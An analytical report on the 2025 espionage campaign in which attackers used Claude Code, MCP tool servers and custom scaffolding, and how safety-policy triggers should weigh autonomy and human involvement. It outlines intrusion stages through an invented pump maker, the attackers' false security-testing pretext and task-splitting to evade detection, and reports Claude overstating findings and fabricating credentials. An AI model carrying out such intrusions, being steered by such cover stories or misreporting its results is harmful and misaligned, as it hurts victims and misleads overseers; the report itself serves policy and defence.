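# The 2025 AI-orchestrated espionage campaign and the unit of cyber hazard

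## Cyber intrusions, AI agents and what safety rules count

The 2025 AI-orchestrated espionage campaign was a series of computer intrusions that the AI company Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that its own model, Claude, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

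Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards for models that can run a whole attack by themselves, and a California law uses similar language. A rule of this kind is a full-operation trigger, meaning that it takes effect only when a model can run, or has run, a whole attack largely by itself. It is unclear whether a model has carried out a full operation if it does most of an attack but people approve each main step. Anthropic believes the 2025 campaign is the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", while the think tank IAPS calls the attackers' agent "semi-autonomous" in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. Both descriptions are compatible with the same facts, but they give different weight to a few human decisions.

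### The stages of an intrusion

Northgate Pumps is an invented company with 300 employees that makes pumps for water utilities. Someone wants its design drawings. The intrusion might go roughly like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the attackers list the Northgate machines that anyone can reach from the internet, and find a customer portal running outdated software with a published flaw.
2. Initial access: they use the flaw to run their own commands on the portal's server. They are now inside, though only on one machine of little interest.
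3. Credential theft: a settings file on that server contains the password of a maintenance account, which they copy.
4. Lateral movement: they try the password on other machines in Northgate's network, and it works on the engineering department's file server.
5. Data theft: they search the file server, pick out the drawings and copy them to a machine they control.

Security specialists use longer lists. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American research non-profit MITRE, has 14 headings where the Northgate story has five. The extra ones include persistence (keeping a way back in) and defense evasion. Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws on both lists and adds that some stages are bottlenecks, much harder for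 attackers than the others. Discovering a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months. At Northgate the flaw was already public, so the slow part would probably be the search through the network and the files.

In a real intrusion, attackers also repeat earlier steps. If the password fails everywhere, they return to the portal server and look for another. A person or program has to track which passwords they have tried on which machines and decide when to move on. This work is called orchestration, and it consists of splitting an attack into tasks, ordering them, tracking progress and deciding when to start the next stage.

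### Agents, Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools, so that it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop". Suppose an attacker tells an agent to list Northgate's public machines. The model writes a request to run a scanning program. Ordinary software around the model runs the scan and adds the output to the model's input. That output includes the portal's version number, so the model's next request might be a search for known flaws in that version.

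Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer around the model that supplies tools and manages what the model sees. Through it, Claude can read and edit files and run any command the user could type into a terminal. It can also hand tasks to subagents, which work separately and send back a summary, and keep notes from one session to the next. Anthropic built these features for writing software, but penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their own networks) also work in the terminal, and their standard programs run there just as a programmer's do.

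A setting controls how often Claude Code asks its user for permission. In the current version's manual mode, it asks before every file edit and terminal command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The same model can run in either mode.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, is a common format for connecting models to outside tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, a single plug that replaced many kinds of cable. To connect a network scanner, a developer writes a small program, called a server, that wraps the scanner. Claude Code acts as the host. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, description and required inputs.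 When the model requests a scan, the host routes the request to the server, which runs the scan, and the result goes back to the model. Adding a password tester or a web browser then takes one more server and no changes to the rest of the system.

By July 2026, developers were downloading the Model Context Protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the design of the user's controls to whoever builds the application. Attackers who build their own application can therefore put the approvals wherever they like, or leave them out.

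### Three candidate units of hazard

Any safety rule for cyberattacks needs a unit of hazard, the thing it counts as dangerous. The candidates are a component skill, a whole operation, and uplift. Three versions of the Northgate attack show how these units differ. In version A, a skilled attacker does everything by hand, except that a model writes the program that tries the stolen password on other machines. In version B, an agent works through all five stages but stops for a person's approval before it uses the flaw, before it uses the password, and before it copies the drawings out. In version C, a person types in Northgate's name and a request for the drawings, and the agent retrieves them.

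| Unit of hazard | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component skill | One skill | Skills at every stage | The same skills as in B |
| Whole operation | No | Depends on how much human involvement the definition allows | Yes |
| Uplift | A little saved time | Large, and larger for a novice | As in B, and more if the attacker runs many at once |

A component skill is the ability to do one part of an attack, such as scanning a network or testing stolen passwords. Developers often measure skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an isolated practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests are fairly cheap, give a clear score and can provide early warning. But skills have a weakness as a unit of hazard, because defenders need nearly all the same ones. Northgate's own security staff would want a model that can spot the flaw in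 the portal so they can patch it. Someone who counts only skills also can't tell version B from version C.

An end-to-end operation is an attack carried through every stage, from target to result. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the ability of AI systems to execute end-to-end attacks "without human intervention" as one of two core thresholds in company policies. A page later, the report loosens this to "fully, or mostly, automated cyberattacks with minimal human intervention", which Version B arguably meets even though it does not meet the stricter wording. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026) uses a third phrase, "without meaningful human direction", under which it is debatable whether three approvals count as meaningful.

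The Forum's reason for singling out full automation is that human attackers have limited skill and limited hours, while an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without a break. That's a good reason, but it doesn't obviously support a line at zero human involvement. Say that the Northgate intrusion would take one skilled person 80 hours by hand, and that the three approvals in version B take ten minutes each. Human time per target falls from 80 hours to half an hour, a factor of 160, and one operator could handle sixteen Northgates in an eight-hour day. Version C removes the last half hour too, which matters to an attacker who wants thousands of targets. For an attacker with a list of thirty, most of the gain has already arrived in version B. (The numbers are invented; the point survives fairly large changes to them.)

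Uplift is the extra harm, speed or scale an attacker gains from a model compared with working without it. Rodriguez and colleagues divide it into capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Version B gives capability uplift to a novice who could never have entered Northgate's network, and mostly throughput uplift to a state intelligence service that could have entered anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring both types by how long a stage takes with and without the model, how often it succeeds, how much expertise it still requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it elsewhere.

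Uplift seems closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires a comparison with an attack that never took place. Researchers can approximate the comparison in a controlled trial by giving some participants a model and others only a search engine, but nobody can rerun a real espionage operation without the model. According to the Forum's report, companies also promise to act on "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without a shared definition of either term. Their policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out what well-resourced state groups could do with the same tools. This omission is a problem here because Anthropic attributes the campaign to a state-sponsored group.

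### Capability triggers and event triggers

Rules also differ in the evidence that triggers them. A capability trigger depends on what a model could do when tested, while an event trigger depends on what happened in a real incident. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which the companies generally check against test results. Google DeepMind's policy has both kinds of trigger, though for AI research rather than hacking. One level applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" with a substantial effect, and another when it "can fully automate" the work of a research team.

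Suppose version B has happened and investigators have complete logs, which show a person approving three steps. An event trigger that requires an attack without human involvement would not be met. The approvals are only weak evidence about whether a capability trigger has been met, because a person's involvement does not show that the model needed it. The attackers may have kept the approvals because the agent kept making mistakes, because they wanted to choose which files to steal, because they worried that a clumsy move would alert Northgate, or because they had orders to clear each break-in with a superior.

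*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the general version of this argument. It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and treats that as a choice separate from the agent's capabilities. An agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy even if it is very capable, while a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple task.

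Research systems show that human approval is largely a design choice. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 47 offensive systems and 35 defensive ones. Of the offensive systems, 39 operate largely without human approval, while about 86 percent of the defensive systems include some kind of approval step. This is probably because a mistake does more harm on one's own network than in an attack experiment, rather than because defensive systems use worse models. The survey's figures describe how researchers built these systems, not how well they work, and an attack program that runs without approval may still fail most of the time.

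For the same reason, a single attack that succeeds with nobody watching is weak evidence of reliable capability. The target may have been easy, or the attackers may have failed against many others first.

Better evidence comes from what the human operator did at each approval point, where they reviewed the model's findings and decided whether the attack should continue. An operator who accepted fifty requests in a row unchanged was probably unnecessary, and removing the approvals would mainly have made the attack faster. If the operator rejected a third of the requests and rewrote the plan twice, the attack depended on human skill, even if the model issued every command.

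### Five jobs a person might do

"Human involvement" is therefore too coarse a phrase to describe an incident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, similarly criticizes the common treatment of "human oversight" as a single role. Five jobs in an intrusion are worth separating: choosing the target, orchestrating, doing the technical work, checking results, and approving the next stage.

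Even in version C, a person chooses the target, which is Northgate and its drawings. If that choice counted as human involvement, no attack that a person ordered could be a full AI operation, and the category would include only attacks that models start on their own initiative. Those attacks are a real but different hazard, so target choice probably deserves little weight here.

Orchestration is the job that an account of who did what is most likely to omit, because ordinary software can do it, as can a person or a model. In *Building effective agents*, Willison highlights a distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic draw between workflows, in which models follow a pattern that a programmer fixed in advance, and agents, in which models direct their own process. An attacker could write a script that always runs the five Northgate stages in order and calls a model for each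 one. Nobody would then be orchestrating during the attack, but a person would have made the plan weeks earlier. In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic predicted that the code surrounding the model will become a better marker of the most dangerous attackers than the techniques they request from it.

Agents have also tended to fail at orchestration. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises the failures described in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state and could not recover from simple errors. Models have improved since then, but the failures remain instructive because an agent could have every component skill on the list and still fail in all of these ways.

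The technical work includes running the scans, writing the code that exploits the flaw, trying the password and copying the files. It takes up most of the hours when people carry out an intrusion by hand, so a percentage of "work done by AI" mostly reflects this job and can be very high even when a person still does the other four.

Checking results and approving the next stage can look identical in a log, where both may appear as a person reading a summary and typing yes. Checking whether a stolen password works takes technical knowledge, while approval takes only authority. The difference mattered in the campaign because, by Anthropic's account, Claude sometimes claimed to hold credentials that did not work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets conditions for an approver in defensive work, including that the person sees the evidence and its uncertainty, and does not count someone who falls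 short as oversight. If we apply this to Northgate, an attacker who approves summaries without reading them adds a delay and a decision but no skill, and the model could very likely have continued without them. An attacker who tests each password first is doing work that the model would have to take over before version B could become version C.

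## What Anthropic reported about the campaign

Anthropic found the campaign through automated systems that search activity on Claude for signs of misuse. In mid-September 2025, one of them flagged a pattern that staff then investigated by hand. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, described this sequence to Congress that December. The printed record of the hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains several details missing from Anthropic's own report.

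Graham said the alert came within two weeks of the first offensive activity Anthropic could confirm, so the confirmed part of the campaign began in early September at the earliest. When a congressman asked why detection had taken that long, Graham answered that the attackers hid the origin of their traffic behind a private network, split the work into pieces that looked harmless individually, and falsely told Claude that it was legitimate security testing. According to Anthropic, the attackers were detected because they kept up the activity for so long.

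Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. On 13 November it published a full report and a shorter post for general readers, and it corrected the post a day later. Anthropic originally wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. It changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is at least hundreds of times slower.

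### Targets, results and attribution

The attackers went after roughly thirty organisations in four sectors: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic hasn't named any of them. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and Graham told the committee in writing that most of the attempts failed. If a handful means between three and six, the attackers got into somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of their targets. The true number could be a little higher, since Anthropic can see what happens on Claude but not what happens on a victim's network. (Readers may also come across a figure of thirty breaches, which appears in the opening line of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an otherwise very informative article. It is a mistake. Thirty is the number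 of targets.)

According to Anthropic, the few organisations that the attackers entered included major technology corporations and government agencies. The attackers stole sensitive information in some of these cases, according to a news account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Anthropic said the attackers did not breach the US government, but would not comment on whether they had tried. One congressman at the hearing spoke of an attack on American organisations, though Anthropic's report does not give any victim's nationality.

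Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Other evidence is circumstantial. The operators worked roughly nine to six, broke for lunch, according to Graham, took weekends off and appeared not to work on a Chinese holiday.

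China rejects the accusation, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd for Chinese state hackers to choose a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Hackers can easily imitate office hours, and many intelligence services would want to target technology companies and government agencies, so the attribution rests mainly on the infrastructure evidence, most of which Anthropic has kept private. The attribution matters little for deciding whether this was a full AI operation, but it does matter for assessing uplift.

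The office hours also bear on how autonomous the agents were. An agent that needs no human input has no reason to stop when the operators do. If Claude's own activity paused whenever the operators did, then the agents mostly ran while someone was at a desk, and people supervised the campaign more closely than the headline percentages suggest. If only the human inputs paused, the agents may have worked through the night. It is hard to tell which happened because Anthropic's report has no hour-by-hour record of activity.

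### The attackers' system

The attackers wrote little new hacking software. Most of their tools were free, open-source programs of the kind that penetration testers use: network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases and analysing compiled code. They connected these to Claude through a set of Model Context Protocol servers, each of which covered one kind of work, such as running commands on dedicated machines, controlling a web browser or analysing code. Instances of Claude Code, each with a narrow task, used these tools. According to Graham, the attackers spread the instances over many accounts and had separate instances handle separate pieces of the attacks on different targets.

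The whole system, which Anthropic calls the framework, included a layer that tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. Suppose one Claude instance finds the flaw in Northgate's portal on Monday, and a second instance, with no memory of the first, starts work on Tuesday. The tracking layer gives the second instance Monday's findings and its next task. In the real campaign, attacks could resume after days without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

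Anthropic's report is ambiguous about how much of the orchestration Claude itself did. One paragraph describes Claude "as an orchestration system" that split attacks into tasks for sub-agents. The next describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, where the surrounding logic kept track of the attack and managed the transitions. These descriptions could both be accurate if Claude planned the steps inside a phase while ordinary code controlled the order of the phases. That is probably the right reading, since CyberScoop also describes extensive backend code for making sure that each step ran correctly. The more of the orchestration Claude did, the closer it came to doing the job at which agents have tended to fail, whereas any part handled by the code was work that people had done before the first attack began.

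Klein said that people built the framework, and he told CyberScoop that building it was "the hardest part of this entire system." After that, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. Anthropic does not say how long the framework took to build, and its estimate that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort seems to cover running the attacks rather than preparing for them.

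Whether to count that labour depends partly on how often the attackers could reuse the result. Three months of programming (an invented figure) would be a substantial human contribution to attacks on thirty targets, but a negligible one to attacks on three thousand. Another group that obtained the code would have to do almost none of this work. Anthropic has a similar worry, and expects the approach to spread quickly because the custom work went into connecting existing tools, not into new techniques. A system can be hard to build the first time and easy to copy, so this is compatible with Klein's remark about difficulty.

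### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets and entered them into the framework, which then set Claude to work on several at once. Anthropic describes Claude's part in this phase as minimal. An intrusion involves five jobs: choosing the target, orchestrating, doing the technical work, checking results and approving the next stage. People did all of the choosing and, by building the framework, much of the orchestrating.

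Claude took over the technical work in the second phase, reconnaissance. It catalogued the targets' systems, examined how they handled logins and looked for possible weaknesses, keeping the work on each target separate. In one of the successful intrusions it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. Against other targets it listed hundreds of services. Operators gave no guidance during this work, but Klein said that Claude returned a list of its findings and did not go on to penetration testing until a person had reviewed it.

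In the third phase Claude searched for flaws it could exploit, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether that code worked. In the one example Anthropic gives in detail, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw of a well-known type, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and reported its findings. An operator read the report and approved the attack, and Claude then used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal systems. People again did the checking and approval, but the approval came fairly late, after Claude had already tested the exploit.

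The fourth phase was credential theft and lateral movement. Claude collected passwords and certificates from the systems it could reach, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. Human operators again did the checking and approving, but Anthropic describes the approval in two ways. In its general summary, operators authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its account of this phase, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which would leave Claude free to move through less sensitive ones without approval.

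Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted data, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. Analysts normally do that sorting, so Claude took over some of the judgement about results as well as the technical work, though people kept the final approval.

In a second worked example, the extraction of a database, that approval came late. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the database, copied out account details, created a hidden account that would let the attackers return, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. Anthropic's list includes a human step only after all of this, when an operator reviewed the findings and approved what to take. The operators may have given Claude standing instructions to create the hidden account, but the example includes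 no separate decision about it, even though a lasting way back in is arguably as harmful as the stolen data.

In the sixth phase Claude wrote documentation, as it had done throughout. Its files recorded the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, and the methods it had used. The files, which no person had to write, made it easy for one operator to take over from another. People decided what to do with the results, and Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access to additional teams for longer-term operations. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, so it is unknown whether those teams used AI. Its account is therefore end-to-end in that it runs from the choice of a target to the theft of data. If the group meant to stay inside these networks for months, Claude may have carried out only the first part of a longer operation that relied more on people.

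### Human time and approval points

Anthropic put times on its two worked examples:

| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3 to 4 percent |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4 to 5 percent |

Anthropic gives only ranges, so the shares in the last column are calculated from the two shortest times and from the two longest. Pairing the longest human time with the shortest AI time raises the human share to about 14 percent in both examples.

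On these figures, an operator who only reviewed runs could keep 18 to 30 of them going at once. Graham's preliminary estimate of the gain is lower, with one operator using Claude doing the work of a ten-person team. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since Graham was comparing Claude with human hackers, not counting parallel runs. A lower estimate still makes sense, because operators had other things to do besides reviewing.

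The same explanation may account for why a human share of 3 to 5 percent is well below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The difference could include time spent entering targets, redirecting the model, and validating its output, part of which it had made up. Two minutes is enough to read and approve a summary but not to retest an hour of work, so the operators in the first example either trusted Claude's report or checked it at some point that the example leaves out.

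Anthropic names three decisions that stayed with people:

- whether to move from reconnaissance to active exploitation
- whether to use stolen credentials to move through the network
- which data to take and keep

Version B of the Northgate attack has its approval points in the same places. In its shorter post, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Hacking campaign" almost certainly means the attack on a single target, because the full report uses the word that way and because three approvals for each of thirty targets would total 90. Four to six decisions per target would total 120 to 180 if every attack had been completed, but most attempts failed, so the real total was presumably lower. The estimate is consistent with CyberScoop's reading of Anthropic's attack diagram, in which at least four steps involve a person checking Claude's output or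 sending Claude back to do more work.

Graham listed these approvals among the campaign's limitations. He wrote that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points" because the models still requested approval before moving on. But a request for approval doesn't show that the model needed it. The attackers may have programmed the framework to stop and ask, Claude Code's permission settings may have produced some of the requests, or Claude's training may have made it tend to check in before drastic steps. In the first two cases, the attackers could have removed the approvals by changing some code or a setting, which would have turned version B into something close to version C within an afternoon, though not necessarily one that worked. A trained tendency would have taken more effort to get around.

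Anthropic does not say which of these it was, or how often operators refused or changed the plan. But the caption to its diagram describes Claude returning to the operator for "review and further direction", which suggests that operators sometimes did more than give approval.

### Anthropic's response and its claim of a first

After banning the accounts, Anthropic improved the classifiers that look for hacking-related activity and began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. It gave partners, including rival AI developers, technical indicators of the attack, which are traces that defenders can search for in their own logs, but did not publish them. "Within private circles, we are sharing," Klein told CyberScoop.

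The company also used Claude extensively to analyse data from the investigation. It cites this to explain why it continues to release models that attackers can use in this way, arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it useful to defenders. In his testimony, Graham asked Congress to expand government testing of models, set up faster channels for sharing threat intelligence, and help get capable models to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

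Anthropic could do all this only because the attackers had used a model that runs on a service it monitors. If they had run a downloadable model on their own machines, no AI company would have seen the requests, and investigators would have had to infer the use of AI from traces on the victims' networks. When Graham argued for keeping advanced chips from China, he said that attacks using Chinese models as capable as Claude would be much harder to detect. Event triggers would also be harder to apply to such attacks, because they need someone who saw the incident, preferably with logs that show which steps a person took.

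Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further misuse of Claude, from hacking to fraud, in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor).

Anthropic describes the 2025 campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention. It compares the campaign with a "vibe hacking" case it had reported that summer, in which people directed the work much more closely. Anthropic also says this was the first documented case of agentic AI gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. This second claim is less ambitious and probably safer, because it depends on who the victims were and whether Claude got in. It would hold even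 if the operators had done twice as much as Anthropic thinks.

The wording of the first claim varies. The full report uses "largely executed without human intervention", the shorter post uses "without substantial human intervention", and Graham's written testimony uses "highly autonomous". All three phrases allow for some human involvement, but the qualifiers are easy to drop when repeating the claim. At the December hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said the case showed that attackers could now run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction". Klein had been more careful in November, when he told CyberScoop that the attackers still needed a human operator and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

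## How well the evidence supports the claim of autonomy

Klein's phrase "not fully automatic" and the figure of 80 to 90 percent came from Anthropic within days of each other. They don't conflict, because any share below 100 percent means people did some of the work. But Anthropic has not explained what it counted, so it is hard to tell how much people did and whether a better model or some extra code could have done it instead.

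### What the percentage is a share of

Anthropic has applied the figure of 80 to 90 percent to four different totals. Its full report credits Claude with that share of "all tactical work" and people with 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Its post for general readers says the attackers used AI to perform 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in his oral statement that the figure was a share of the work that had previously required humans, and in his written statement that it was a share of the campaign's tasks.

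Claude's share of the work depends on whether the total includes all the work or only the tactical work. Tactical work includes scanning, writing exploits and testing passwords, but not choosing targets or deciding whether to continue, which Anthropic says people did. If those strategic jobs made up a tenth of all the effort, Claude's 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work would be 72 to 81 percent of the whole, and the human share would be 19 to 28 percent. The two statements in the full report match exactly only if the strategic work took almost no effort. Anthropic probably made one rough estimate and described it loosely.

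Other writers stated the claim even more loosely. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of "the operation", and IAPS used nearly the same words. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) gives only the top of the range in its title and treats a share of the work as a degree of autonomy. These are different, because an agent that does 90 percent of the work and cannot do the rest will stop and wait for a person every time.

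Anthropic says it based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula and no definition of a task. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If one or two operators replaced those ten, 10 or 20 percent of the original human labour remained, which matches the range. This fits Graham's oral wording well, but Anthropic does not say it calculated the figure this way, and the ten-person comparison is a preliminary estimate.

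### Time, actions and decisions

Anthropic gives times for two examples, which allow a check on its figure of 80 to 90 percent for Claude's share of the campaign. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the total time was therefore between just under 1 percent (two minutes to Claude's four hours) and 14 percent (ten minutes to one hour). In the database example, it was between 1.4 and 14 percent. Claude's share across the two examples was thus between 86 and 99 percent, mostly above the range Anthropic reports for the campaign. At the midpoints of Anthropic's time ranges, the operators would have had to spend roughly two to six times as long to account for 10 to 20 percent of the total.

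Clock time is an odd measure of who did the work, though, because the human share depends on how fast the model runs. If an attack takes Claude two and a half hours and the operator six minutes, the human share is 4 percent. If a faster model did its part in 15 minutes and the operator still needed six, the human share would rise to 29 percent, even though the attack would be no less autonomous.

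Other units give very different answers:

| Unit counted | Human share | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 1 to 14 percent | Anthropic's two timed examples |
| Actions | 0.6 percent | Six human decisions alongside 1,000 actions by Claude (the 1,000 is invented) |
| Labour a human team would have needed | About 10 percent | One operator in place of ten people |
| Decisions to enter the next stage | 100 percent | The three decisions that Anthropic says people kept |

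A count of actions overstates the share of whoever does the small, repetitive ones. It also depends on what counts as an action, since a network scan is one command but may send thousands of probes. The last row has the opposite bias, because it counts the three decisions that Anthropic lists, all made by people, and leaves out the many smaller ones that Claude made, such as which password to try on which system. A rule about attacks "without human intervention" is closest to what the last row measures, and a figure for tactical work doesn't measure that.

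Anthropic also treats speed as evidence, writing in its full report that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Three requests per second fits Anthropic's corrected figure for the peak. If ten attacks were running at once, each would account for about one request every three seconds. One person couldn't type commands that fast across ten targets, so something was automated. But an ordinary script can send requests just as fast, so the speed doesn't show whether the model chose its next step or a program called it in a fixed order.

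Anthropic's remaining evidence is that Claude read far more data than it wrote. The company infers that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader. That is plausible, but a person pasting in a large file and asking for a short summary would produce the same pattern.

### Who chained the steps together

An agent that plans its own attack can leave the same trail of scans, logins and stolen files as one that answers a series of prompts from a script. Anthropic's full report supports both interpretations. It describes Claude as the orchestrator, but also as an engine inside a larger system that advanced the attack by "sequencing Claude's responses and adapting subsequent requests". Anthropic's other accounts attribute more of the work to people. According to the post, the attackers themselves "broke down their attacks into small, seemingly innocent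 tasks", and Graham told Congress much the same.

Readers of the report have interpreted it differently. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, described the AI as the attack's "central brain" and its overall orchestration layer. IAPS wrote that Claude Code alone cannot conduct autonomous cyber operations, and that the attackers overcame this with custom scaffolding, the code around the model.

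The attackers hid their purpose by giving instances of Claude small tasks without the wider context. If Claude split the work into these tasks, at least one instance must have seen much of the plan, and only the cover story about authorised security testing could have deceived that instance. Ordinary code could have split the work without any instance needing to see the whole plan. Anthropic reports both the small tasks and the cover story, so the deception doesn't establish whether Claude or code split the work. It does suggest that the attackers had a reason not to give Claude the overall plan, whether or not Claude could have managed it.

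The claim of autonomy depends heavily on what "adapting subsequent requests" involved. Suppose that in the Northgate attack, Claude reports that the customer portal runs an outdated version of some software. A script could insert the version number into a prompt that someone wrote months earlier, asking for known flaws in that version. The request would change in response to a discovery, but a person would have decided in advance how to use that discovery. Alternatively, an instance of Claude could read the report, guess that the portal's maintenance account also exists on the engineering server, and write a task that no one had foreseen.

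With the script, people fixed the order of the steps and the model supplied the component skills. If a step fails in a way the script's author did not expect, the attack stalls until someone intervenes, whereas a model that writes its own next task might recover.

If people chained Claude's tasks together, the model and the program ran the operation jointly. A company that tested only the bare model might correctly find that it could not complete an attack, and still miss the danger. IAPS therefore recommends that evaluators test models with offensive scaffolding in realistic conditions. If Claude did most of the planning, the attackers' code was closer to a convenience than a necessity, and the model itself was much nearer to a full-operation trigger. The attackers' prompts and a record of how often the framework departed from its default order would probably settle the question, but Anthropic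 has published neither.

### False findings and the work of checking

Claude's reports to its operators were unreliable. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had not. Anthropic gives no error rate. It says the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully, which it calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

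How much Claude's errors hindered autonomy depends on the kind of error. A program can detect a false password by trying it, and it can also catch a false report of a successful break-in. The attackers' framework included a callback system, in which a successfully exploited machine contacts a server that the attackers control. If no contact arrives, the exploit has probably failed, whatever Claude reports. Public information that Claude labels as secret is harder to catch, because someone has to know or find out what the company has already published. Bad judgements about which files are valuable are also harder to catch.

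This fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that Claude was most autonomous during data collection, where its mistakes were probably hardest to catch automatically. Claude may have appeared more autonomous in that phase partly because nobody checked its work until the end. If so, the attackers may have stolen a lot of worthless material.

There is also the matter of where the checking took place. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. An operator who tested a password in a separate terminal, or spent an afternoon reading stolen files, would have left no trace in the company's logs. Nor would a colleague who set up the attackers' servers. The estimate of 10 to 20 percent is therefore probably closer to a minimum for human effort than to a central estimate. (The attackers could also have used other AI models out of Anthropic's sight, which would push the true figure the other way.)

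*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis of national access to advanced AI, uses the fabricated results as an example of capability and reliability advancing at different rates. That seems right for this campaign, because Claude could carry out nearly every step of an intrusion but its operators couldn't rely on its reports of what it had done.

### The sceptics' objections

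Many security researchers immediately doubted the report, and a few called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The most common complaint was that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intrusion, which it shared only with partners. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) notes that investigators usually publish such indicators, and that American and allied agencies had recently done so for another set of Chinese intrusions. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but received no answer.

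Private sharing helps the partners, but other organisations can't check whether they were targets, and independent researchers can't confirm that the intrusions took place. Publishing the indicators would still do little to settle the argument about autonomy, because an attacker's server has the same address whether a person or a model launched the attack from it.

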